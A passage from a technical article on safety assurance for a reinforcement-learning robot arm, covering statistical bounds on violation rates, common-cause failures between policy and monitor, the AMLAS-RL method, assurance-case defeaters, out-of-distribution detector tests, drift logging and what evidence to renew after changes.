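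With 1,000 recorded runs and a stated confidence of 99.9 per cent, the extra training narrowed the estimated range for the probability of a violation from 11–41 to 9–18 per cent for a four-legged walker, and from 21–48 to 10–15 per cent for a cart balancing a pole. The same amount of ordinary training gave ranges of 20–45 per cent for the walker and 21–43 per cent for the cart.

The method is therefore a good guide to where a policy needs more practice, but violations in up to 15 per cent of runs are far too many for a safety function. More runs would reduce this figure only slowly. In the simplest case, with no violations and a boundary that has one adjustable parameter, the theorem that Prashant and Easwaran use reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. For 1,000 runs and a δ of 0.001, the violation probability ε could still be as high as 0.69 per cent. Their shortened version wrongly gives zero in this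 case, so engineers should use the full theorem.

The bound also assumes that the recorded runs are representative of those in service. In a plant, this may be the hardest assumption to defend, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. A new supplier or a worn gripper is enough to make it false.

### When one fault defeats two layers

Splitting the system into layers reduces the number of test hours. Suppose the policy requests a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and a monitor misses one such request in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through at a rate of

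0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour,

or once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose 10 per cent of the dangerous requests come from camera faults that also blind the monitor. All of these get through, so the rate rises to

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 per hour,

which is a hundred times worse.

| Dangerous requests with a cause that also blinds the monitor | Average time between dangerous movements (hours) |
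|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 9,100 |
| 10% | 990 |

Improving the monitor hardly helps once there is a shared cause. In the 10 per cent case, cutting the monitor's ordinary misses to a tenth lengthens the average interval by less than 1 per cent. Meeting level d would require shared causes to account for less than 0.01 per cent of the dangerous requests.

Testing can easily fail to reveal this problem. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000, engineers need to test it on 3,000 such requests without a miss. These would take 300,000 hours to occur naturally, so engineers replace the policy's commands with dangerous ones. At one a minute, the test takes 50 hours. But if the camera works perfectly throughout, the test includes none of the cases in which the monitor is blind.

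The engineers therefore need a second set of tests, with faults in anything the two layers share. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, loose, vibrating sensor mountings, and software that expects Celsius when another part of the system uses Fahrenheit. For the connector cell, the tests should include a smeared lens, a frozen image, delayed frames and a wrong calibration file. The two layers may also share the power supply, the clock and the training data.

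Giving the monitor a different sensor, such as the joint encoders, is better evidence of independence than any practical number of tests. Similarly, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states that engineers should not pool evidence in an assurance argument without considering dependence, common causes of failure and the conditions under which each piece is valid.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

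Evidence is easier to obtain if engineers plan for it before training. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) sets out a method, AMLAS, for collecting evidence throughout the development of a learned component. AMLAS assumes fixed data sets, which reinforcement learning doesn't have, so Imrie and colleagues adapted it as AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal with limited energy while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones.

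| Stage | What engineers do | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | Set limits for success, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into terms that the developers can use | Keep them unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Write plans for training, internal tests and verification | Place all objects at random, and add starts close to the obstacle for verification |
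| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, train, and run the internal tests | Train for 500 episodes, then run 1,000 trials |
| 5. Model verification | Have an independent team test the policy | Run 500 random trials, 250 close to the obstacle, and a model check |
| 6. Model deployment | Test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors | Not reached |

Each stage also produces its part of the written argument. The developers cannot see the verification plan while they train the policy, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

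The vehicle had to reach the goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions. It was allowed to stay in unsafe zones for at most 20 time steps, the point at which a structured hazard review had found a substantial risk to the cargo. The collision probability had to be at most 10 per cent.

| | Limit | Internal tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
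| Goal reached with energy left (%) | at least 60 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Average time in unsafe zones (steps) | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision (%) | at most 10 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets the requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise returning to stage 3. The independent plan revealed this weakness, which the random trials had missed.

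The general results are weaker than they look, though, because with 304 successes in 500 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 57 per cent. If it is 60.8 per cent, showing that it exceeds 60 would take about 10,000 trials. The evidence on collisions is much stronger in the random trials, where even a cautious estimate of the collision rate is below 8 per cent. Near the obstacle, the same estimate is about 11 per cent, so the 250 trials don't show that the vehicle meets the collision limit there.

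The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averaged across missions. If half of the missions spent 5 steps in the zones and half spent 26, the average would be 15.5, yet half of the missions would exceed the 20-step limit. Engineers should have counted the missions that exceeded it. The reward may also need attention, because it subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Spending 100 steps in the zones therefore lowers the reward by no more than hitting the obstacle once.

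For the model check, the verification team reduced each state to the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and two distances. They estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 further trials and analysed the model with PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. The calculation on the reduced model is exact, but the results are still uncertain because the transition probabilities are estimates from trials.

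In the published formulas, the definitions use status 2 for a collision and status 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties swap the two numbers. As written, the properties require collisions in at least 60 per cent of missions and allow the vehicle to reach its goal in at most 10 per cent. The reported percentages suggest that the actual check used the right labels. However, a model checker would not have flagged the wrong ones, so a second person should review formal properties as carefully as code.

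### Writing the argument so that others can attack it

An assurance case supplements test results with the reasons they are sufficient, often in a diagram that uses goal structuring notation. Bragg and Habli describe the notation's main symbols. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal, and a parallelogram contains the strategy for splitting that goal into smaller claims. Rounded rectangles give context, such as the operating domain. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support. At the bottom, circles refer to the evidence.

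In their own 2018 argument for reinforcement learning, they claim that the system is acceptably safe because it is always in a safe configuration, changing safely to another configuration, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. They left the supporting evidence for later work. They meant the argument for systems that keep learning, and a frozen policy needs the claim about changing configuration only when someone updates the policy.

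A neat diagram can hide a weak argument, so reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. A defeater can attack one of three things:

- the context, for example because the operating domain omits evening light
- the evidence, for example because all the tests used one gripper
- the inference, for example because a high detection rate doesn't show that the arm stops in time

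For each defeater, the builder must produce evidence against it, change the design, or openly accept the remaining doubt. One proposal, which Eilers and colleagues adopt, is to measure confidence by how many of the known defeaters the builder has eliminated. Eliminating eight out of ten does not give the argument an 80 per cent chance of being right, because one of the remaining two may invalidate it and the count omits any defeaters nobody has identified.

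Many defeaters for a learned controller involve no broken part. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with such hazards. Its standard, ISO 21448, covers road vehicles and requires the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. Under the standard, engineers set acceptance criteria and reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues consider SOTIF a much better framework for learned systems than traditional functional safety, which seems right where no part is broken. A robot builder can apply SOTIF's reasoning but still needs ISO 13849 for the interlock.

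### Does the grid-world argument hold for a robot arm?

Eilers and colleagues published part of an assurance argument for an uncertainty estimator. Its top claim is that the remaining risk of colliding with obstacles is sufficiently low. The strategy is to identify why the policy might be inadequate, then reduce the effects during development and in operation. The estimator is one of the measures used in operation. It is an observer outside the policy that monitors for gaps unknown to the developers.

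The safety argument improves in rounds. The policy alone is not good enough, so the first round adds a plain vote count. If the safety claim requires fewer than three missed hazards per thousand, the plain count still falls short, and the second round adds a corrected count, which meets the limit. A third round could reduce the false alarms. This procedure is sensible, but the limit of three per thousand is only an illustration. In a real case, the builder must derive the limit from the acceptable risk before looking at the results.

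The missed-hazard rate is also an average over all positions in the grid. Converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often a robot comes close to something unfamiliar. The claim that the observer is external needs support, because the voting networks receive the same input as the policy and learned in the same kind of environment.

The largest gap is the assumption that an alarm always leads to a safe detour. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested that step with other detectors on a simulated seven-joint arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. Under training conditions, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, with no dangerous drops. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm. They replayed the episodes to work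 out whether freezing the arm early enough would have prevented the drop.

| Change (100 episodes each) | Successful episodes | Critical episodes | Preventable by freezing the arm | Critical episodes with a timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each direction | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
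| Box close to the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% |

The last column shows the results for the best of three detectors, a model that predicts the next state. Averaged over the five changes, it raised the alarm in time for only 65 per cent of critical episodes, and its false-alarm rate was 81 per cent. The other two detectors raised the alarm in time for 52 and 55 per cent, with slightly more false alarms. Yet the best detector scored very well on the usual measure, rating a random step from the changed conditions as stranger than one from the familiar conditions about 90 per cent of the time.

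Freezing the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical episodes, so even a perfect detector would have left 47 dangerous drops. Most of these involved the moving box, where the robot needs a better fallback than standing still. The detection rate depended heavily on the type of change, so an average over known changes is a poor guide to the rate for an unknown one.

The experiment used a different estimator from the voting ensemble and a simulated arm, so it does not show that the ensemble would do equally badly. But it undermines the inference that an estimator prevents harm because it detects novelty. An assurance case for an arm can reuse the structure of Eilers and colleagues' argument, but it needs new evidence for every number. Eilers and colleagues leave open whether their own evidence would be enough for certification.

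Other studies point to further defeaters. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that leading detectors cannot identify disturbances that are correlated over time. In the connector cell, such a disturbance might be a force sensor error that drifts slowly, so that no single reading looks odd. Results on published test suites can also be misleading, because developers may tune later detectors to the anomalies in them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing against families of anomalies that the developers have not seen.

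### An assurance case for the connector cell

An assurance case should begin with a claim narrow enough to check. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, it should identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the fenced connector cell, the top claim could read: "With policy version 3, estimator version 2 and the listed gripper, the cell inserts connector types A to D behind the closed fence without unacceptable risk of injury." A separate claim covers damage to parts.

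| Claim | Main evidence | Defeater to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the arm nor a thrown part can hit anyone outside the fence | Measured reach with the longest tool; parts released towards the panels at top speed | A new gripper extends the reach |
| The arm stops before anyone who opens the gate can touch it | Reliability calculation for the interlock; stopping times at full speed, load and reach | The brakes wear |
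| The policy's computer cannot delay or cancel the stop | Separate hardware; stops triggered while that computer is overloaded or has crashed | Both depend on one network or power supply |
| Workers use the gate as intended | Records of entries and repairs; observation of several shifts | Frequent false alarms tempt them to wedge it open |
| Damage to parts and tools stays acceptable | Production tests; tests of the estimator and fallback | An unfamiliar housing looks familiar to the camera |

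Only the claim about damage relies on the uncertainty estimate. The builder can check this by deleting the estimator from the diagram and confirming that the injury claims still stand. The estimator can still affect those claims indirectly, because each false alarm that ends in a call for help brings a worker through the gate. The builder should therefore state in the case the maximum number of entries per shift that the claims assume.

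The estimator can detect only some departures from normal conditions. Hodge and colleagues separate situations outside the operating domain from those inside it that the model never learned properly. A type E connector is outside the connector cell's domain, while a rare version of type B is inside it but may be missing from the training data. A barcode reader on the tray can exclude type E far more reliably than an uncertainty score can, and a light meter can check the lighting. The estimator is needed mainly for gaps that no simple sensor can detect.

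The claim for the estimator could be that it catches at least 90 per cent of unfamiliar housings before the pins bend, with false alarms in at most 0.1 per cent of familiar cycles. To support the detection rate, it must catch 29 different unfamiliar housings without a miss, since a detector that caught exactly 90 per cent would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. If it misses one, the test needs 46 housings in total. Twenty-nine insertions of the same white housing would count as one example. Someone other than the estimator's developers should choose the housings. To support the false-alarm rate, the cell must run 3,000 familiar cycles without a false alarm.

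Late alarms count as misses. The slowdown and fallback stay active throughout the tests, and the fallback has to lift the connector out. The builder should also repeat the tests with a smeared lens and with delayed images.

The uncertainty estimate would be a poor safeguard for people in a cell without a fence, even if it caught most dangerous movements. If the policy requested a dangerous movement once in 100 hours and the estimator caught 99 per cent of them, one would still get through every 10,000 hours. That is 100 times the maximum rate for performance level d, even before allowing for causes that make the policy and the estimator fail together.

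The automotive system SMIRK is a precedent for including a monitor in the safety argument. Its developers combined an out-of-distribution monitor with a safety case in goal structuring notation, according to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026).

### Logs and drift

The assurance case can become invalid even if the software doesn't change, so somebody has to keep checking its assumptions. Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading indicators, which give warning before anyone gets hurt. In the connector cell, useful leading indicators are gate openings, stopping times, contact forces, slowdowns and uncertainty scores.

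The log should record the versions of the policy, estimator and threshold, every alarm and the system's response, and whether the insertion succeeded. AMLAS-RL calls for sequences of states instead of single errors, since the cause may lie several steps back. Storing everything is possible but takes a lot of space, since two cameras recording 128 by 128 pixel images ten times a second produce about 28 gigabytes of uncompressed data per shift. Instead, the system can keep the last minute in memory and save it permanently after an alarm, a failed insertion or an operator's intervention. It should also save some ordinary cycles at random so that someone can look for failures that raised no alarm.

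The plant can check for drift by counting alarms. If the cell normally has three false alarms per shift and they are independent, nine or more will occur by chance only about once in 260 shifts, so a shift with that many deserves investigation. An increase in the average from three to four would not stand out in one shift, but over 20 shifts it would raise the expected total from 60 to 80, and chance alone would produce a total that high less than 1 per cent of the time. The plant can also insert the same set of reference connectors every week and compare the forces, which helps to separate wear in the machine from variation in the parts.

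These counts don't measure risk directly. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint is violated but don't quantify confidence in the probability of failure. To update the assurance case, engineers have to compare alarms with what happened to the parts, separately for each connector type and lighting condition. They should be suspicious if alarms become less frequent after somebody raises the threshold. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

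### What to repeat after a change

*Who Improves the Robot?* also calls for checking the policy, monitor and backup controller together whenever one of them changes. The check covers detection errors, response delays and whether recovery still works. For instance, a retrained policy may approach the housing faster, so an unchanged detector raises its alarm too late. The builder can decide in advance which evidence each change would invalidate.

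| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Scenario tests; estimator, threshold and timing; fallback from the new positions | Interlock and stopping times, if speed, load and reach limits are unchanged |
| New alarm threshold | Missed and false alarms; timing; a production run with the fallback active | Tests of the policy alone |
| New type of connector | Hazards of the part itself; scenario tests; estimator and threshold | Interlock |
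| New gripper | Reach, load and stopping times; braking model in the filters; policy and estimator tests | Logic of the interlock |
| New camera or lamp | Policy and estimator tests, including lens faults | Interlock and stopping times |
| Updated safety controller | Full validation of the safety functions | Tests of the policy alone |

Retraining does not invalidate the most expensive evidence, and the tests of the policy itself can be short. About 370 insertions, which take roughly an hour, are enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 99 to 97 per cent with 90 per cent probability, while wrongly rejecting an unchanged policy 5 per cent of the time. The insertions should include the old connector types, since training on a new one can make the policy worse at the others.

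The plant also needs to be able to restore the previous version if the new one performs poorly. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) argues that replacing a learned capability needs to be controlled, as using it does, and proposes compatibility checks and rollback. In the connector cell, the policy, estimator, threshold and filter settings should form one numbered package that technicians install and restore together. If they restored only the old policy, it would run with a threshold calibrated for the new one, a combination that nobody has tested.
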